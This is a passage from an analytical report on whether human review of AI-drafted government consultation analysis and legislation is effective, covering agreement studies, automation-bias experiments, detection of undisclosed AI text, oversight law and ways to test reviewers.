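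The real reviewers matched each other on 65% of answers, well above 53%, so they probably often agreed about what needed correcting. The design also doesn't guarantee that the tool will match reviewers more often than they match each other. If Consult had made obvious mistakes in 27% of answers and every reviewer had corrected them in the same way, the reviewers would have matched each other every time and the tool only 73% of the time.

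The two F1 scores also come from different rounds of the study. The score of 0.710 between reviewers is from the first round, and the tool's 0.816 is from the second, after experts had reworked the themes. Clearer themes make agreement easier, so two reviewers might also have scored higher in the second round.

In a separate test on three questions from a campaign website, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two sets of reviewers in the first round, while the reviewers scored 0.48 with each other. People were slightly closer to each other than to Consult, although the difference may be chance. In the second round, Consult scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. Comparing that score with the reviewers' 0.48 from the first round would make Consult seem far more reliable than people, but the only comparison within a single round had them about level. The low first-round scores also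 show that reviewers were willing to change many of Consult's answers, so anchoring can't have been overwhelming.

The water announcement makes the bolder claim that Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. A fairer comparison is between the 55% and the 64% to 69% of answers that reviewers left unchanged, which still favours Consult, but by much less.

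Neither the UK government nor the Independent Water Commission says whether the water reviewers saw the tool's themes first. The reviewers probably did, since answers can be called unchanged only if people started from the tool's answers. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) also notes that these reviewers added new themes to around 12% of responses. The water study therefore probably has the same weakness as the welfare study.

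### Tests that began with a blank form

In the November 2024 test of Consult, two policy advisers each chose themes themselves for 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser gave the answers she or he considered correct. GPT-4o matched the senior adviser on 62% of responses, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. The advisers matched each other on only 62%.

Both advisers were closer than the tool to the person whose judgement counted, although these figures could also be used to argue that the tool agreed with a person as well as two people agreed with each other. DSIT also reports that the advisers made procedural errors, such as skipping a response, in almost 2.5% of cases, and needed six hours for work that took Consult three minutes. A department that mainly wants to know which themes are common may be better off with a tool that is a little worse but 120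 times faster.

The British transport department has tested its own similar tool, which uses Google's Gemini models and assigns a theme to a response only if most of several model runs agree. The tool's F1 score was 0.75 when people had labelled the responses without seeing its answers, and 0.93 when social researchers edited its answers in live consultations.

Anchoring probably explains only part of that gap. The two tests used different questions, and the department upgraded its models along the way. Crowdworkers also helped label eight of the 11 questions in the blind test. On the other three, which the department's own researchers labelled rigorously, the tool averaged about 0.82. That would leave a gap of 0.11, which could still make a mediocre tool look good.

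The tool found about 90% of people's themes in both tests, so the gap in F1 scores came from themes it assigned that people had not chosen. In the blind test, people had chosen only 71% of the themes it assigned, compared with 96% when people edited its answers. People who start with a blank form leave out many themes that they would accept if the tool had already ticked them.

This could mean that reviewers are approving themes that aren't in the response, and the researchers said that the tool sometimes "read too much between the lines". It could also mean that the tool is reminding reviewers of themes they would have overlooked, in which case seeing its answer first improves their work. Agreement scores can't show which is happening.

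The transport evaluation gives some evidence in Consult's favour. Where several people had labelled the same responses, the transport tool generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. The order of themes by frequency was also similar in the blind test, with an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order. On one question the correlation was only 0.51, but many of its themes were almost equally common, so small differences in counting changed their order.

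### What a fair comparison would show

A department could settle most of this with one experiment. It would fix the list of themes, take a random sample of responses and randomly assign reviewers either to label the responses from a blank form or to edit the tool's answers. Experts who didn't know where each set of themes came from would then choose the best set for each response, as the raters in Colorado did with questionnaires.

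The government's claim would hold if the tool agreed with the reviewers who started from a blank form as closely as those reviewers agreed with each other. Comparing them with the reviewers who edited the tool's answers would show how much those answers influence people. The experts' choices would show whether that influence is good or bad, and whether a person who edits the tool's answers does better than the tool or the person alone. No published evaluation of Consult seems to have made these comparisons.

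The same experiment could check whether the tool misreads some groups more than others. In the welfare study, Consult scored 0.819 for people who reported a disability and 0.815 for those who didn't. The similar scores are reassuring, but if reviewers tend to accept the tool's misreadings, they could do so for disabled respondents too. The Department for Transport compared its tool's answers with labels from people who hadn't seen them, and found no systematic difference by age, disability, ethnicity or first language. But it recruited the respondents through an online research site, so they may have written more fluently than many people who answer consultations.

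### Choosing the themes

People may add more when they choose the themes than when they check each response. A theme missing from the list won't be counted, however carefully people check the responses. In its blind test, the transport tool found 75% of the themes that people had identified. Its users now review the list against a random sample of responses, which takes an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses, or 96 seconds each. That is five times as long as the median check in the welfare study. The department makes checking individual labels optional because it thinks people's time is better spent on the themes and the final report.

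In the Scottish consultation, the policy team's edits to Consult's list of themes helped in some places and probably hurt in others. Consult had grouped "all protected characteristics" into one theme, and the team split it to see what people said about each characteristic. They knew which decisions the analysis had to inform, information the model lacked. But they also shortened the list elsewhere. When they later reviewed the answers they had marked "Other", they often found that Consult's original long list had covered them, and they concluded that they should have changed its themes less. In those cases, the model alone would probably have produced a better list than the model and the team together.

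Counting themes also overlooks rare but important points. When the welfare evaluation compared rankings, it ignored themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, which is sensible if the aim is to find the most common views. But suppose 5,000 people complain about the cost of well tests and one plumber points out that the approved test can't detect lead from a particular type of pipe. The plumber's answer may be the only one that should change the policy. The transport tool looks for such points, and in live consultations reviewers kept most of those it found. The reviewers could see the tool's suggestions when they decided, so nobody knows how many such points both they and the tool missed.

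## When does human review become nominal?

Governments usually promise that a person will check what a language model writes. In Britain a lead human drafter remains responsible for legislation, and the US House lets AI help write a bill but not finalise it. These promises are worth little if the reviewer would approve a bad draft too. Human review becomes nominal when it is formally required but has little chance of changing the outcome.

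Whether a review is nominal depends on what the reviewer would have done with a bad draft. A reviewer who approves every draft may still be doing her job, because the drafts may all have been good. To stop the well-testing amendment that mistakenly fined landlords for a missing rent book, she would have to notice the subsection number and know enough law to see why it is wrong. She would also need time to look it up and the authority to send the draft back even if the minister has promised a bill by Friday. She has less reason to insist if she bears none of the consequences of a bad law.

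One weak condition can make review ineffective even when the others are strong. Suppose a reviewer has time to read half of the drafts properly, notices 60% of the serious faults in those, and can get 70% of the faults she notices fixed. Her office can truthfully say that a qualified person approved every draft, but she stops only 21% of serious faults (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7).

### Ben Green's case against human oversight rules

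*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that nearly all the evidence is against these policies, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people the tool recommended releasing.

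Green also objects that a human check can make a bad system look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics complained, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency can also blame the reviewer if something goes wrong. After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

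Agencies often adopt a tool because it does better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green would therefore require agencies to justify a tool in writing before they use it, with evidence that the people checking it can catch its mistakes. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

One reply is that an office can design review well and measure whether it works. Green accepts that some improvement is likely and calls its limit an open empirical question. How well review works also depends on the task. Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Checking references in a bill should be easier, because a lawyer can look up the cited section, while a judge has no way to look up what a defendant will do. Finding a group of people whom the drafters overlooked is harder than checking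 references, because no source lists them.

Review has worked in some settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In the Colorado unemployment trial, adjudicators clearly improved the questions that a model had drafted. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that review nearly always fails, though Green is right that a rule requiring a human reviewer proves nothing by itself.

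### What experiments on reviewers have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Psychologists studied it in aviation, medicine and the military long before language models. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot else to think about, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People may fail to act because the system gave no warning, or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Training reduced the bias in these studies but didn't remove it. The systems studied mostly gave alerts and recommendations, so this research is better evidence about people's habits than about how well they read a draft bill.

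Automation bias doesn't always appear. In Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A third experiment, with civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this selective pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made officials more alert.

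These experiments weaken the claim that officials trust machines more than people, but review can become nominal even without such a bias. An official who accepts memos too easily, no matter whether an expert or a model wrote them, still misses their errors.

Tests with written drafts are more directly relevant, and some of the best involved doctors. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-generated reply. Four replies contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty replies unedited, Epocrates reports, and three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. The test was a simulation, and doctors may take more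 care when a real patient will read the answer. But errors were also unusually common, and the doctors had only 18 messages to deal with, which may have made the errors easier to catch.

In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students at an American university wrote short research proposals and received eight suggestions each from GPT-4.1. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down why. Among the 129 students compared, those who only had to choose accepted flawed suggestions 65% of the time, while those who had to give reasons accepted them 41% of the time. The students who gave reasons also accepted good suggestions slightly more often (86% against 81%),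 so the requirement didn't make them too suspicious.

This is encouraging, but 41% is still a lot of bad advice, and many of the reasons were superficial. The students also had little at stake, and some lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad suggestion. An experienced lawyer might do better with the same form, or might start filling it in with a stock phrase after dozens of drafts.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that requiring more work from reviewers can also make review worse. The study asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when they had to enter the right figure after flagging a wrong one. People who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, which suggests that giving reviewers a stake in the result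 may do little if approving a figure is still easier than correcting it.

The difference between the two experiments may come from which decisions took extra work. Tao and colleagues asked for a reason whether the student accepted or rejected a suggestion, whereas in the other experiment only a correction took extra effort. Some agencies require staff to give a written justification and get a supervisor's approval when they overrule an algorithm. Green lists this requirement among the measures worth evaluating, but it makes agreeing with the algorithm easier than overruling it.

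### How more drafts can let more errors through

Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours a week. Before her office used a language model, she received ten drafts a week with four errors in each. The model halves the number of errors per draft, but it also makes drafts so easy to produce that colleagues start to send her 40 a week. The number of errors that get past her is:

errors let through = drafts × errors per draft × (1 − share caught)

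The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on how long she can spend. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) borrows a rule from search theory, in which a person who checks for *t* minutes finds a given error with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/κ). The constant κ is larger when errors are harder to find. If κ is 87 minutes, she catches 75% of errors in two hours and 29% in half an hour. These numbers are invented.

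| | No model | Model, same number of drafts | Model, four times as many drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a week | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Errors in each draft | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Review time per draft | 2 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Share of errors caught | 75% | 75% | 29% |
| Errors let through a week | 10 | 5 | 57 |
| Errors left in each document | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The model halves the number of errors that get through if the office keeps writing ten documents a week. If the office writes 40, nearly six times as many errors get through as before, and the average finished document is worse even though the first draft was better. To get back to ten errors a week, the model would need to make fewer than 0.4 errors per draft. Spending about three hours reviewing each draft would also work, but 40 drafts would then take about 120 hours a week, so the office would have to hire five more reviewers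 like the current one.

The result depends on the assumed rule. If most errors are obvious, half an hour of review may catch nearly as many as two hours. The reviewers who checked Consult's labels took a median of 19 or 23 seconds per answer, which may be enough to check a one-line complaint about cost. Legal drafts take longer because the reviewer also has to read other parts of the statute. If the House drafting office receives more AI drafts, its attorneys can't refuse to help a member just because they already have as many drafts as they can sensibly review.

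A deadline has the same effect as extra volume. An agency that wants a rule ready for White House review in 30 days may keep every stage of checking but allow less time for each, a change that would not show on an organisation chart.

### Why better drafts may get less scrutiny

A sensible reviewer checks less when a model improves, because each minute of checking finds fewer faults. Lijo works out where she should stop. Suppose a missed fault will later cost someone *c* minutes and a fault found now takes *R* minutes to repair. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an undetected fault remains is greater than:

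κ / (*c* − *R*)

If κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, she should stop once that chance falls to about 0.85%. This threshold doesn't depend on the model's error rate. A better model saves her time because she reaches 0.85% sooner, but the finished documents contain as many faults as before. They contain fewer only if the model's error rate falls below 0.85%, and then she should not check at all.

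A reviewer who overestimates the model checks too little. If she believes that its error rate is a tenth of the true rate, and still thinks some checking worthwhile, she stops early and lets through ten times as many faults. Lijo tested a version of this in October 2026 with an AI system that reviewed AI-written briefs based on company filings. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment did not test people, and an AI reviewer that follows stated costs may react more sharply than an official would. But an official can easily form the same mistaken belief after a month of good drafts.

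Rare faults may also be harder to notice even when someone is looking for them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in images resembling luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The effect may be smaller for bills, since reading one takes longer than glancing at a scan. Still, a lawyer who has found nothing wrong in 200 drafts probably reads the next one less carefully than she read the first.

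Good writing also makes errors harder to spot, because a muddled clause would show the reviewer where to look. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that a model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible as well.

### Lost skill, first impressions and shared responsibility

Reviewers need practice to recognize errors in a draft. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited notes written by a model. An audit of 50 drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the passage, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. A single passage can't establish a pattern, but the result fits the Institute for Government's worry about junior officials who never learn to write the documents they will later have to check.

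Experienced reviewers can lose skill too. Green cites research from 1983 which found that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and erode the operator's skills. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, people in highly automated work gradually get worse at detecting errors and resisting pressure to conform, especially when the burden of questioning the system seems to outweigh the benefit. An office may not notice this decline for years, because the reviewers keep their titles and continue to approve drafts.

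Seeing a model's answer also changes what people think. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants made a guess, then saw a language model's answer and could revise their own. They moved towards the model's answer, though less when it was wrong. There was no evidence that they ended up more accurate than the model alone. Participants who also saw arguments for both possible answers moved about a third less towards the model's choice, but the arguments didn't make them more accurate. A reviewer can therefore be less swayed by a model without getting better at spotting its errors.

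Adding reviewers helps much less when they rely on each other's checks. Suppose an analyst, her manager and a lawyer each catch half of the faults that reach them. An eighth of the faults survive. If the manager instead assumes that the analyst has checked the draft, and the lawyer assumes that both of them have, the manager and the lawyer might each catch only a tenth of the faults that reach them. About 40% would then survive (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9), although the document would still have all three signatures.

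Agreement between reviewers is weak reassurance for a similar reason. Beck and colleagues point out that when several people have seen the same AI suggestion, their agreement can make the result look better than it is. For example, three officials might all approve an AI draft that leaves out a necessary exception.

### Text that someone filed without reading

Occasionally a document's text shows that nobody read it. In 2026, an amendment summary from Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office contained the words "Claude responded." When a screenshot spread, Luna wrote, "Most staff use it," according to The Washington Post.

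According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641*, the office used Claude for the summary, which was later corrected, and not for the amendment itself. The mistake therefore never put the law at risk, but other people depend on such summaries. A 2025 House Rules Committee document states that its amendment summaries are based on information from sponsors. Members who face hundreds of amendments probably read many of the summaries and few of the full texts. People would not have shared screenshots of a summary that described the amendment wrongly in fluent English.

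That is also why such slips can't show how much text goes unread. Researchers have instead tried to estimate how much text comes from models. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) studied 4,209 British texts from January 2021 to April 2026 and a larger Swedish collection. They call all the texts motions, but the British ones are written statements, which ministers use to inform Parliament. Civil servants probably drafted many of these statements.

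The detector was built from 1,400 British texts from 2014 to 2020, before public chatbots, and AI-written versions of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite summarised each text, and then either Gemini or GPT-5 mini wrote a new one from the summary. The detector learned a weight for each common word and pair of words by comparing the two sets. It adds up the weights in a paragraph and labels it AI-generated if the total is positive. For example, "United Kingdom" counts towards AI, while "UK" counts towards a human author. In tests, the detector had an F1 score of 0.94 and wrongly flagged 6.2% of human paragraphs.

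For the newer texts, Suvanto and colleagues ignored paragraphs with weak scores to reduce false alarms. They then looked for texts with at least one flagged paragraph, and separately ran the detector on each whole text.

| Share of British texts flagged | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one paragraph | 2.35% | 3.51% | 4.44% | 6.09% | 8.09% | 15.45% |
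| Whole text | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.29% | 0.23% | 2.12% |

The 2.35% flagged in 2021 must be almost entirely false alarms, because ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022. If the detector made mistakes at the same rate in 2026, about 13% of that year's statements contained AI-generated paragraphs. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) reports a total of 243 texts for the whole period, of which roughly 100 would be false alarms at the 2021 rate.

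The detector's error rate may have changed, though. Flagged texts had already become more common in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only in the last month of the year. Ministers write about new subjects and pick up new phrases, and the detector may wrongly flag some of these as signs of AI. This would be a weaker explanation for the jump from 8% to 15% between 2025 and early 2026. The detector probably also misses some AI text that people have edited heavily.

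None of the texts disclosed the use of a language model. Suvanto and colleagues checked by searching for words such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model" and reading every text that contained one. Non-binding international guidelines for parliaments recommend labelling AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used.

The study can't show whether anyone checked the statements. A civil servant may have asked a model for a paragraph and then spent an hour correcting it. But without a label, the next reader doesn't know to look for a model's typical mistakes, and she probably can't tell that a model was used. In earlier experiments that Suvanto and colleagues cite, people typically did little better than chance at recognising AI text.

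### What the law asks of a human reviewer

With several exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. On a literal reading, any human involvement exempts a decision from the rule, and Green thinks this encourages agencies to add a superficial check. Regulators have rejected that reading. The UK Information Commissioner's Office said in 2020 that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

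Britain has since put a similar test into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. This definition is stricter, but agencies have less need to meet it because the Act also allows solely automated decisions in more cases than before, as long as the people affected can challenge them and ask for a human to intervene.

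Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to the conditions for real review. It requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum review time per document and no share of errors that an overseer must catch, so even a qualified official could still have too many drafts to review properly.

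These laws mostly don't apply to drafting legislation. The data protection rules cover decisions about individuals, and the AI Act's oversight duties cover systems on its high-risk list. The list includes tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but not tools that help a ministry write it. If a council let a model decide which landlords to fine for untested wells, a landlord could demand human intervention. She would have no such right if a model wrote the clause that created the fine, although a mistake in the clause could affect every landlord in the country.

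There are good reasons for the difference. A bill normally goes through public debate and a vote, whereas an automated fine is issued to a landlord without either. But debate checks the text only if some of those voting have read it or can rely on someone who has. For now, the standard of review in policy drafting depends mainly on each office's own rules.

### Remedies that an office can test

An office can test its everyday review by planting errors in drafts, as it can when testing the people who grade a model's drafts. It might plant 50 errors over several months, without telling reviewers which drafts contain them, and remove any that reviewers miss before the drafts go further. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including omissions and wrong definitions. If they are all invented references like those in the Deloitte report, the office will learn only whether reviewers catch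 the easiest errors.

The first tests with planted errors may show that reviewers miss many of them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that in an experiment at a major machine learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. Those reviewers were experts reading technical papers, so missing an error doesn't mean that someone was careless, and it can happen whether or not a machine wrote the text. Planted errors can also make review look better than it normally is, because they increase the number of faults and keep reviewers alert. Planting only a few, at unpredictable times, should reduce this problem.

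Blind second drafts help reviewers catch omissions and avoid being swayed by the model's version. For a random sample of clauses, a drafter works from the instructions alone, and a colleague compares the result with the model's draft. If the drafter covers shared wells and the model doesn't, the office has found a gap that ordinary review might have missed. The exercise also keeps the drafter in practice. Because it takes a lot of staff time, an office might do it for one clause in 20. Reviewers could instead take the quicker step of listing what a clause must cover before they open the draft. Green reports that making a preliminary decision first can improve how people use algorithms, although the participants in *Confirmation bias* guessed first and still did no better than the model.

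Source-by-source checks suit references and quotations. The reviewer opens each source and records the passage that supports the claim, which catches invented books and misquoted judgments that a quick skim could miss. The language model or the drafter can make this much faster by linking each claim to the exact passage. In Lijo's model, easier checking reduces the number of faults that get through review, whereas a more accurate language model often saves only time. An office could test this by giving links to half of its reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each group catches per hour. Links won't reveal a study or an exception that the draft left out.

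A log of rejections and corrections takes little effort to keep, but a higher rejection rate doesn't mean better review. Some guidance treats a reviewer's near-constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, but Green objects that people often overrule algorithms wrongly. A reviewer who rejects 2% of drafts and catches 80% of planted faults would be better than one who rejects 15% and catches 30%. The log is more useful for tracking changes over time. If the number of drafts quadruples while the reviewers' hours stay the same, and the rejection rate falls by half, the manager should find out whether the drafts got better or the reviewers became less careful.

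Disclosure helps the people who handle a draft later. A useful label would list the model and version, the parts it wrote, and who checked them and how. Legislative counsel could then ask that person what a clause is for, and a committee could give more attention to text that only one person had read. But several reviewers of the British evidence review were more suspicious of the draft they knew was AI-assisted, and staff who expect that reaction may not disclose that they used a model. An office could randomly show or hide the label on drafts with planted errors to see whether reviewers who know about the model find more errors or only complain more about the style.
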